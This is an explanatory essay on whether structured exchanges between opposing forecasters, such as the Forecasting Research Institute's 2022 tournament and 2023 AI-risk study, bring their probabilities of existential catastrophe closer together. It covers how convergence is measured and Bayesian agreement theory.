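# Does structured argument between opposing forecasters bring their catastrophe probabilities together?

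## The disagreement and the ways of arguing it out

Researchers who study threats to human survival often estimate the probability that a particular threat, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence (AI), will wipe out humanity before 2100. No such event has happened, so the estimates rest on judgment, and informed people's estimates for the same event can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people, eleven on each side of a disagreement about AI. Before any discussion, one group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the other's was 0.10%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the first group "concerned" and the second "skeptics".

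The organizers picked these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap does not represent the spread of informed opinion. The institute's larger 2022 tournament recruited people for their expertise or forecasting record, regardless of their views. The gap there on AI-caused extinction by 2100 was smaller but still large, at about eightfold (3% against 0.38%).

The disagreement matters partly because unstated probabilities influence policy discussions. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and a research director at the institute, pointed out that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops tend to assume a risk large enough to act on, but hardly any of them state the probability they start from. Once people state their probabilities, they can argue about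 them. A structured exchange is any procedure with set rules in which people who disagree share estimates or arguments and may then revise their estimates. Since 2022, researchers have run several such exchanges on catastrophic risk to find out whether the two sides end up closer together.

### Why researchers look for agreement

Forecasters don't usually need to agree, because events show who was right. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, held forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. As the columnist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*, waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

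Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would do little to settle which forecaster was right. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happened, a forecaster who said 25% would score 0.0625 and a skeptic who said 0.10% would score 0.000001. But if the true chance had been 25% all along, the skeptic would still have had a 75% chance of getting the better score. The probability of no catastrophe is 0.999 under the skeptic's forecast and 0.75 under the other, a ratio of only 1.33. An observer who began evenly split between the two forecasts would, after three quarters of a century, favor the skeptic's by only 57 to 43. A catastrophe would be very strong evidence for the higher forecast, but people might not survive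 to use it.

One question is therefore never enough to judge a forecaster, and reputations are built over many. So far, those questions have mostly been unlike questions about catastrophe. In one comparison of forecasters that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Karger adds that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to questions with a horizon of eighty years and a probability below 1%.

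Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed two substitutes for the missing feedback. Researchers can ask about early-warning signs that resolve within a year or a few, and hope that these are related to the long-run outcome. They can also score people on intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a forecaster predicts other participants' forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, organizers randomly divide proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer, so feedback arrives in days. The reasoning is that teams that cannot confer do best by working out what careful people would conclude, and the simplest way to do that is to think carefully about the question. In an earlier experiment by Karger and others, on questions that resolved soon, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as forecasts of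 the events themselves.

Agreement between opponents is also valuable because they have different information and habits of thought, and each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. If they exchange their best arguments and end up near the same number, that number has at least held up under an opponent's criticism.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that convergence between teams "is no guarantee of truth", because the teams may share a misconception. People also agree because they defer, get tired or split the difference, and these reasons have even less to do with truth. A skeptic at 0.10% and a concerned forecaster at 25% could settle on 12% without either having learned anything. If the skeptic had the better estimate to begin with, the compromise would make the skeptic's forecast far worse.

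For questions that do resolve, the 2022 proposal contains a way to tell good persuasion from bad. It scores an explanation by the average, over everyone who read it, of

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

where p is the reader's forecast beforehand, Δ is the change after reading, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The result is positive if readers moved toward the truth. Take an event that does not happen and a reader whom a clever argument moves from 10% to 30%: the score is 0.01 − 0.09, or −0.08, and the author of the argument pays for having been convincing. It is a neat device, and it needs a value for y. A question about extinction by 2100 has none to offer, so on the questions that matter most researchers can measure whether people came to agree and cannot measure whether they were right to.

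### Who argues, and about what

The exchanges mostly set superforecasters against domain experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, usually ones that resolve within two years. Tetlock's earlier tournaments identified them using questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. A domain expert is chosen for professional knowledge of the risk in question, through published research or work in industry. The label depends on the question, so a nuclear weapons specialist is a domain expert on nuclear war but a well-read outsider on AI.

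Expertise and worry often go together in these studies, but not always. Two of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 study were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

The subject of the argument varies more than the participants. Karger told Rodriguez that earlier writing on AI risk defined the risk as anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, and that his team spent about six months writing definitions before its 2022 tournament. Three outcomes recur, but their thresholds differ between studies.

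In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives both thresholds and contrasts them with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Ord's definition is strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, since it includes cases where many people survive but have no prospect of recovering what they lost. His deadline, 2120, is also later, so his 10% estimate for AI is not directly comparable with the tournament's medians. In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or population below one million, for at least a million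 years.

Changing the threshold for catastrophe can move one side's estimates far more than the other's. The 2023 participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, not much above its 25% for existential catastrophe. The skeptics' median was 1%, ten times their initial estimate for existential catastrophe. Evidently many skeptics thought AI could kill most people but was much less likely to kill nearly everyone, perhaps because some people live in very remote places or because survivors would fight back. A good part of the 250-fold gap was thus about whether a catastrophe that killed most people would go on to end humanity. Two people who argue about "AI doom" without agreeing on a threshold may be answering different questions, and exchanging reasons won't bring their estimates together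 until they notice.

### Four forms of exchange

The oldest of the common formats is the Delphi panel, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panelists give estimates over several rounds, and between rounds the organizers send back a summary of the group's answers, typically the median and the spread. They often also share panelists' reasons as short written comments, especially from people whose estimates lie far from the rest. Panelists don't know who said what, which is meant to keep rank and reputation from influencing the estimates. They usually earn nothing for being accurate or for persuading anyone. Because they mainly see where the middle of the group lies, a drift toward the middle is hard to interpret.

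A persuasion tournament adds competition and rewards. The model is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, partly to learn, in the words of its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, "whether people with opposing views could persuade each other". Forecasters first answered alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged the teams, and finally each team reviewed what the others had produced. Participants shared both numbers and written reasons at every stage after the first. The format does not depend on anonymity, since teammates write to one another for months and learn each other's positions, whatever names they use. The organizers rewarded accuracy on the questions that would resolve soon, reciprocal scores on the long-range ones, and,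 through prizes, good written rationales.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work on a joint project. Each side has to show that it can describe the other's view fairly, and the two then agree in advance what evidence would change their views. They start with reasons and use numbers to test them. The 2023 study paired opponents for one-on-one video calls every two weeks, which would make it hard for participants to stay anonymous to each other, although the published report refers to them by aliases. The reward in ordinary science is a joint publication, but in the AI-risk debates the organizers rewarded respectful perspective-taking, strong arguments and useful test questions, according to the abstract of *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) on Wharton's page for Philip Tetlock.

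Expert workshops are the least structured of the four. Invited specialists meet for one or more days and talk under their own names. They share reasons far more than numbers. If anyone collects probabilities, it tends to happen quickly and nobody scores them, as in a survey Karger came across whose respondents had jotted down forecasts on a range of topics at a conference. Participants can gain influence over the meeting's report and professional standing with the others in the room. A workshop can raise considerations that no outsider would have thought of, but without estimates from before and after, nobody can tell whether anyone changed their mind.

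### What can come of an exchange

If the two sides again start at 25% and 0.10%, both may move toward each other, only one may move, or neither may. When only one moves, it does so either because it learned something the other already knew or because it gave way. The two sides may also move apart, which can be reasonable. A skeptic who reads the best available case for alarm and finds it weak has some reason to go below 0.10%, and a concerned reader who finds the best rebuttals weak has some reason to go above 25%.

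Group figures make these cases hard to tell apart. A median can stay the same while half the members raise their estimates and half lower them. During a study that lasts months, people also revise their estimates in response to news, so a narrower gap at the end does not show that argument narrowed it. Separating the effect of argument from the effect of news would require a comparison group that forecasts over the same months without debating.

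An exchange can also produce something other than a change in probabilities. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations in science, and the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. About 34% said that they or their adversary had updated their beliefs somewhat, 24% described no updating, and the remaining 41% or so gave answers classified as "complicated", including the objection that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. All 29 had finished their projects, so the sample leaves out any collaboration that broke down. They could also run a study together and look at the result, which people who disagree about extinction cannot do, so a third of participants updating looks like an optimistic benchmark for extinction forecasts.

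Forecasters who have argued with each other about catastrophic risk have mostly remained far apart, and researchers and critics have offered several explanations. The simplest is that the two sides may have spent too little time on the question or met only weak versions of each other's arguments. They may instead have different priors, the probabilities they gave a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners with identical priors cannot knowingly disagree, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic in practice. The two sides may also lack shared cruxes, questions whose answers both expect to change their estimates, so that evidence that would settle the matter for one side would not move the other. Some of the gap may come from method,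 if one side reasons from how often comparable disasters have happened (a base rate) and the other from the causal steps that could lead to this particular one. These methods may in turn reflect broader worldviews about how fast the world changes, how well societies cope with danger and how far to trust a long chain of theory. The causes may also be social or motivational. People may defer to their own side or, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, look for confirmation of what they already believe when the risk of an embarrassing score is remote.

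## Measuring convergence when the probabilities are very small

Whether an exchange narrowed a disagreement can depend on how one measures the gap. During the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, wrote that on questions like this one participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Karger, in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, described "about a halving of the difference" in the same tournament. Both descriptions are fair. In percentage points, the gap between the medians fell from 5.5 to 2.62. As a ratio, the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

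### Points, ratios and log-odds

If p is the higher of two estimates and q is the lower, the simplest measure of the gap is p − q, the difference in percentage points. It suits anyone who cares about absolute amounts of harm. If a catastrophe killed all of roughly 8 billion people, an estimate of 25% would imply 2 billion expected deaths and one of 0.10% would imply 8 million, a difference of about 1.99 billion.

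Percentage points also matter when a policy has a threshold. Karger gives the example of a government that wants the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. By the tournament experts' estimate of 12%, it would still need to act, while by the superforecasters' estimate of 2%, it would already have succeeded. But most movement makes no practical difference because it doesn't cross the threshold. A forecaster who drops from 25% to 20% is still far above 5%. One of the skeptics in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to distinguish a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity from a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high", which would mean the two camps already agreed about what to do.

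The ratio, p/q, matters for comparing costs with benefits. Suppose a program would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 25%, the program saves 200 million lives in expectation, and if it is 0.10%, the program saves 800,000, so for the same money it looks 250 times better to one forecaster than to the other. A disagreement between 50% and 60% is bigger in percentage points than one between 0.3% and 3%, but usually matters much less to such a calculation. The ratio's weakness is that it depends on how the question is phrased. The two forecasters differ by a factor of 250 on the probability of a catastrophe, but by a factor of only 1.33 on the probability that there won't be one.

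Log-odds avoid that problem. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 0.10% is odds of 1 to 999. The gap in log-odds is

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

and it comes out the same size whether the question is about catastrophe or survival. The case for using it comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

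The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating on evidence multiplies the odds by this ratio, which adds the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds. Evidence of a given strength therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount from any starting probability, and evidence that two people read the same way leaves the gap between their log-odds unchanged. That gap measures how much evidence one person would need to reach the other's probability. To get from 0.10% to 25%, a skeptic would need evidence 333 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which is a log-odds gap of 5.81 (the natural logarithm of 333).

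The log-odds of a zero probability are minus infinity. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters put AI extinction at exactly 0, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear extinction. To average log-odds, an analyst must drop these forecasters or replace their zeros with some tiny number. Choosing one in a billion instead of one in a million shifts each forecaster's log-odds by 6.9, more than the gap between the two camps in the 2023 study. Using medians largely avoids this problem.

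The remaining measure is the spread within a group, most simply the range

x_max − x_min

where x is either the estimate or its log-odds. The range depends on two people, so the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) is sturdier when a study publishes it. Spread matters because two groups can have medians that are far apart and still overlap, and because members of each group can converge on one another while the groups stay where they were.

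### One set of numbers, several verdicts

Over the eight weeks of the 2023 study of AI risk, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

| Measure of the gap between medians | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.9 | 19.88 | 20% |
| Ratio | 250 | 167 | 33% |
| Log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

A reader can present the same result as some convergence by saying that the ratio fell by a third, or as hardly any by saying that the two sides closed 8% of the distance in log-odds. The fall of a third is less impressive than it sounds, because the ratio would have to fall by a third many times to get from 250 to 1. If every further study repeated this one's result, the medians would meet after about five studies measured in points, twelve measured in log-odds, and fourteen measured by the ratio. This extrapolation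 is not a realistic forecast, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure.

Which group moved more also depends on the measure. In percentage points, the concerned group accounted for practically all of the narrowing, with its median moving by 5 points and the skeptics' by 0.02. In log-odds, the concerned median moved by 0.29 and the skeptical one by 0.18, so the skeptics contributed nearly 40% of the narrowing. Both updates were small and similar in size, as if the concerned group had learned something 1.33 times more probable in a world without a catastrophe than in a world with one, and the skeptics had learned something 1.2 times more probable in a world with a catastrophe than in a world without one.

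The choice of measure also affects how widely spread each group's forecasts appear. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics initially ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a spread of only 3 percentage points but 17.2 in log-odds, which is almost three times the log-odds distance between the two groups' medians. By the end, the skeptics ranged from one in a million to 2%, or 9.9 in log-odds. The concerned group's range went from between 4% and 65% to between 2.4% and 55%, which is narrower in percentage points but very slightly wider in log-odds. At the start, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were one percentage point apart. By either measure, they were much closer to each other than to the far end of their own groups.

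Log-odds seem the best of these measures for judging whether argument persuaded anyone, because they express a change of mind in units of evidence. But using them assumes that people who write 0.0001% mean something different from people who write 0.0000001%, which is doubtful.

### How far a skeptic can expect to move

Low estimates come with a mathematical limit on how much their holders can expect to revise them upward. Suppose someone gives a probability p today and will hold an estimate X after the debate. The person doesn't know X yet, but can think about the values it might take. The average of those values, weighted by how likely each one seems, must equal today's estimate:

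E[X] = p

If the average came out higher than p, the person would already expect the evidence to push the estimate up, and should raise it now. Next, let π be the chance of ending at some level a or above. Those cases alone contribute at least π × a to the average. The other cases can't contribute less than zero, since no probability is negative. So π × a can't exceed p, which gives

π ≤ p/a

For a skeptic at 0.1%, the chance of later moving to 1% or more is at most 0.1/1, or 10%. The chance of reaching the concerned group's 25% is at most 0.4%. The chances are this high only if every other outcome of the debate leaves the skeptic at exactly zero. If an unpersuaded skeptic would settle at 0.05% instead, the chance of reaching 1% is at most about 5%.

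The limit constrains the concerned forecaster less than the skeptical one. A concerned forecaster at 25% could, without inconsistency, expect a 75% chance of ending at 0.1% or below, provided that they would be nearly certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. So when a study brings the two together and measures change in percentage points, most of the movement will tend to come from the concerned side, even if everyone is equally open-minded.

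Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give a more general version in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate. They prove that, for someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who will eventually learn the answer should therefore expect total movement of 0.1875 starting from 25%, and of about 0.001 starting from 0.10%, nearly 190 times less. An eight-week debate settles only a fraction of the uncertainty about 2100, so both people should expect much less movement than these totals.

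We should therefore expect an attentive skeptic to make only a small revision, and such a revision is not evidence of stubbornness. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series of very small changes is never enough to reject the hypothesis that a person is updating rationally. They examined more than three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that, on average, the forecasts moved about 20% too much.

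A rational forecaster's most likely revision may even be away from the other side. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that the rule constrains only the average of future estimates, so a forecaster can expect many small steps one way and a rare large jump the other way. For example, a skeptic at 0.1% might see a 5% chance that the debate will produce evidence alarming enough to justify 1%. In the other 95% of cases, the estimate has to fall to about 0.053% for the average to stay at 0.1%. If a whole group of such skeptics saw the same evidence, there would be a 95% chance that all of them finished lower. The median would then nearly halve, the log-odds gap would widen by about 0.64, and a before-and-after comparison would record divergence even though every skeptic had updated rationally.

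None of this shows that 0.1% is the right forecast. A person can respect the limit and still start from a foolish number. The limit also applies only to what people expect, so a skeptic who does meet strong evidence should move a long way. A stubborn skeptic would make the same tiny changes as a fair-minded one who heard nothing new. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask beforehand what would change their minds and by how much, which is the purpose of the value-of-information scores attached to cruxes.

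### What can pass for convergence, or hide it

In a group of eleven people, the median is the sixth-highest answer. In the 2023 study, five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised one only to correct a typing error. The median of 0.12% does not show these opposing changes. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so on average they moved away from the concerned group while their median moved toward it. The gap between the two groups' means shrank by 16% when measured in percentage points, but by less than 2% when measured as a ratio or in log-odds.

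The mean also works poorly with very small probabilities, because the highest answers dominate it. A single skeptic at 3% accounted for half of the skeptics' initial mean. If that person alone had moved to 2%, the mean would have fallen by 0.09 percentage points, slightly more than the entire recorded fall.

Rounding can also distort measured convergence. People tend to answer in round figures, and someone who answers in multiples of five can't move down from 25% by less than five points. The steps are coarser in log-odds at the low end. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% is a change of 0.69, so a skeptic who uses one decimal place could take in a fair amount of evidence and still write 0.1%. Rounding can therefore hide real movement by skeptics and make a slight change in the concerned group's thinking look like a definite step.

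Regression to the mean is a concern whenever researchers choose people for their extreme answers. Anyone's estimate varies from one occasion to the next, and people chosen on an unusually high or low day will tend to give more moderate answers later, even without any argument. The 2023 study has some protection because its organizers chose the skeptics by their forecasts in the previous year's tournament and then took a fresh starting estimate. Much of any such drift should therefore have happened before the debate began. An analyst who later selected the pairs furthest apart on that starting estimate would reintroduce the problem.

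When forecasters drop out, the median can shift even if nobody changes their mind. If five experts give 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two highest leave, the median falls from 6% to 2%. This could have happened in the 2022 tournament, where 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing only the people who answered both times, but they still don't learn how those who left would have responded.

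News may have changed the forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out when the 2023 study began, and governments were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, gave the policy response as a reason. Karger raises the same possibility for 2022, when growing attention to AI safety may have reassured the experts. Both groups' medians fell that year, which fits a common cause at least as well as it fits the groups persuading each other. News could also mask convergence, since an alarming event could raise the concerned group's estimates while a good argument was lowering them. Karger warns against relying on the statistical test as well. Its p-value (the chance of a result at least this large if nothing real had changed) is below 0.05 only if the forecasts are assumed to be independent, and these forecasters had spent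 months reading each other's arguments.

A shorter interval between surveys leaves less time for news to affect the answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave identical surveys before and after a talk, two-sided conversation and question session at Harvard, and matched the answers of 89 attendees. Attendees may still want to please the speakers, and Soares co-wrote the book under discussion.

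The better remedy is a comparison group of non-debaters, drawn at random from both camps, whose narrowing researchers can subtract:

effect of exchange = (narrowing among debaters) − (narrowing among non-debaters)

News, rounding and regression to the mean should affect the debating group and the comparison group about equally, so subtracting one group's change from the other's should roughly cancel their effects. The effect of dropouts would cancel only if people left both groups for similar reasons. The 2023 study had no comparison group, and its 22 participants were hardly enough to form one. Splitting them would have left five or six people from each camp in the debate.

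### Asking for odds instead of percentages

A survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT is a reason not to take the numbers in these comparisons at face value. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of human extinction by 2100 of 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

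The researchers then asked people from the same sample again, using a different format. They first showed ten reference events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X in the phrase "1 in X". The median estimate dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction.

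The first figure is 750,000 times lower than before and the second 600,000 times lower, although nobody had offered these people an argument about extinction in between. In log-odds, each shift is more than 13, over twice the initial gap between the concerned and skeptical camps in the 2023 study. In percentage points, the larger shift is 5.

The experiment changed both the answer format and the list of examples, so it can't show which one caused the difference. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered a good deal. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that they think the risk is very low. The second explanation seems quite plausible. Someone who means "possible, but very unlikely" may write 2% on a percentage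 scale and 1 in 30 million next to a list of freak accidents, without having a firm view about which is closer to the truth.

The lower answers aren't necessarily better. Morris says people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. The "1 in X" format can also mislead. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers sometimes take the larger denominator for the larger risk, so that 1 in 700 seems more likely than 1 in 500. Reference events can help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. But this is one person's answer to one question, about a risk that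 statisticians can measure by counting deaths.

Researchers have begun to test elicitation methods on such countable questions. By September 2024, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate low probabilities than others, though Karger cautioned that the result might not hold up. The institute also planned to test whether top forecasters give consistent answers about very rare events, and whether their estimates are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability.

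Nobody has shown that the switch to odds affects trained forecasters as much as it affects the public. At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried it on superforecasters or domain experts. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a weaker effect, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that a weaker effect could still be large. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% for AI-caused extinction would become about 1 in 260,000.

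## When exchanging arguments should produce agreement, and how differing priors prevent it

The two camps in the 2023 study of AI risk were still far apart after eight weeks of argument. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that this can't happen under certain conditions. If two people have the same prior, and their current estimates for an event are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if they have different information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that as students they couldn't believe the result, and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow.

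### What the theorem assumes

Aumann assumes that the two people share a common prior, which means they would give the same probability to everything if they had the same information. He also assumes that each updates by Bayes' rule on what they have privately learned. Finally, their estimates have to be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their estimates and trust each other meet this requirement.

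To prove this, suppose Ann and Ben share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Ann puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. Consider the set of all situations consistent with their common knowledge. Ann's private evidence may differ from one situation to another, but it always leads her to 25%, so the probability of a catastrophe across the whole set is 25%. The same reasoning about Ben's evidence gives 0.1%. Under a shared prior, the probability across the set can have only one value, so their estimates can't differ if both are common knowledge.

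Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben estimate the chance that it is red. Both know that cards 1 and 4 are red and that 2 and 3 are black. Ann privately learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben privately learns only whether the card is number 4. The card is number 1. Ann knows that it is low, so her estimate is 1/2. Ben knows that it isn't 4, which leaves one red card in three, so his estimate is 1/3.

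Each can work out the other's estimate before anyone speaks. Ben knows Ann's is 1/2 because either clue would have led her to that number, and Ann knows Ben's is 1/3 because she can tell he has ruled out card 4. They still disagree because Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his estimate. He can't exclude card 3, and if the card were 3, Ann wouldn't know whether he put the chance of red at 1/3 or was certain of it.

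Ann and Ben then take turns stating their probabilities. Ann says 1/2, which gives Ben no information. Ben says 1/3. If Ann's clue had been "high", she would now know that the card was number 3 and drop to zero. Instead she says 1/2 again, so Ben learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 as well.

### Agreement as a conversation

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people with a common prior who keep announcing their estimates, and updating on what they hear, will reach the same estimate after a finite number of rounds if there are finitely many things each could have learned. But for any number n, there is a case in which both repeat their conflicting estimates for n − 1 rounds and agree only in round n.

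Their 2023 paper goes further, showing that almost any finite exchange of estimates, however erratic, could be the start of a conversation between two ideal reasoners with suitable private information. The only exception is when someone announces 0% or 100% and the next estimate is different. A record of forecasts from a debate therefore can't prove by itself that the participants were unreasonable. This is a fairly weak defense of real debaters, since the private information has to fit the transcript exactly. It also doesn't cover the seven forecasters in the 2022 tournament who put AI extinction at exactly zero while others disagreed.

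People in these conversations change their estimates by making inferences about evidence they can't see. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, contrasts this with haggling in a market. In one example, a coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and it lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, without knowing whether the other saw the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favors heads. When one of them announces this, the other goes up to about 94%, because the announcement may reflect a second flip. If they had split the difference, as hagglers do, both would have stayed at 90%.

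Forecasters can also agree without having used everything they know. Suppose two people each roll a fair die out of the other's sight, and both roll a six. Each puts the chance of a match at 1/6, and repeating that estimate to each other won't tell them that they match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because even slightly unfair dice would make the announced probabilities reveal the rolls. But the listener would have to infer exactly what the other person saw from a difference as small as that between 16.8% and 17.0%, so human forecasters do better to describe their evidence.

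The conversation might still take absurdly long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with that conjecture and proved roughly the opposite. Two people with a common prior will come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. As long as they are likely to be further apart than ε, each message raises the average of their squared estimates by more than δε², and that average can't exceed 1. So coming within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes at most 1,000 messages.

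Aaronson's bound is in percentage points, which makes it less helpful for very small probabilities. Forecasters at 25% and 0.10% are already within 25 points of each other. Guaranteeing that they come within 0.1 points, with the same 90% probability, could take up to ten million messages, although they might need far fewer. The calculations are a bigger obstacle, because Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that it isn't practical. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds the open question of when the estimate that two people agree on is also approximately correct.

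### Whether forecasters meet the conditions

Real forecasters aren't ideal Bayesians, but this matters less than one might expect. The forecasters Augenblick and Rabin examined revised their predictions only about 20% too much on average. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews results that relax Aumann's assumptions. In these results, even people with many biases shouldn't knowingly disagree, provided they have a "rational core" that treats their own hunches as data, much as a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff.

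Forecasters who tell each other their estimates also come close to common knowledge of the numbers. They may not trust each other's judgment, though, and Aumann himself suggested that people who respect each other may still suspect systematic errors. But the distrust would have to be extreme to explain a 250-fold gap. Cowen and Hanson point out that a person's estimate has to be a weighted average of what they would believe if the other person were reliable and what they would believe if not. Suppose a skeptic would accept 25% if sure that the concerned forecaster had reasoned soundly. If the skeptic thought there was even a 10% chance of that, their estimate would have to be at least 2.5%. To stay at 0.10%, they would have to put the chance at 0.4% or less.

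Few people can have such a low opinion of an opponent with a good forecasting record. More plausibly, the two have different priors, so the skeptic wouldn't accept 25% even after learning everything the opponent knew and finding no error in the opponent's reasoning.

People also expect others to keep disagreeing with them in a predictable direction, which they shouldn't if they share a prior. Aaronson gives the example of Bob, who puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice, who tells him she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. He might say 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't be able to predict whether he will go above or below 90%. By this standard, a concerned forecaster who announced 25% should have expected skeptics to move to around 25%. The skeptics' median moved to 0.12%, and it is hard to imagine that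 anyone in the study was surprised. Hanson writes in the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that humans "foresee to disagree" in this way.

### Whether it is honest to keep disagreeing

Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, by which they mean that people violate standards of rationality that they hold others to, not that they lie about their opinions. People with a common prior should agree even if nearly every other assumption is weakened, so Cowen and Hanson look for differences in priors that could sustain disagreement. DNA can't hold a separate opinion on every topic people argue about, so a few general attitudes must account for much of the difference. The most likely one is each person's belief that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.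 Such a belief, combined with chance differences in mood and framing, could produce lasting disagreement about anything. Yet people complain about this kind of self-flattery when they notice it in others.

The argument fits catastrophe forecasting only in part. Superforecasters have scored records and domain experts have years of study, so each side has some evidence that it is better at part of the problem. Cowen and Hanson would answer that the two sides should also converge on who reasons better, since that is a factual question too. That follows if the two sides share a prior about each other's abilities, but that assumption is in dispute.

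The usual reply is that rational people may start from different priors. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Stephen Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that preferences are personal but resist saying the same of probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. It requires a person's beliefs to be internally consistent but doesn't require them to match anyone else's.

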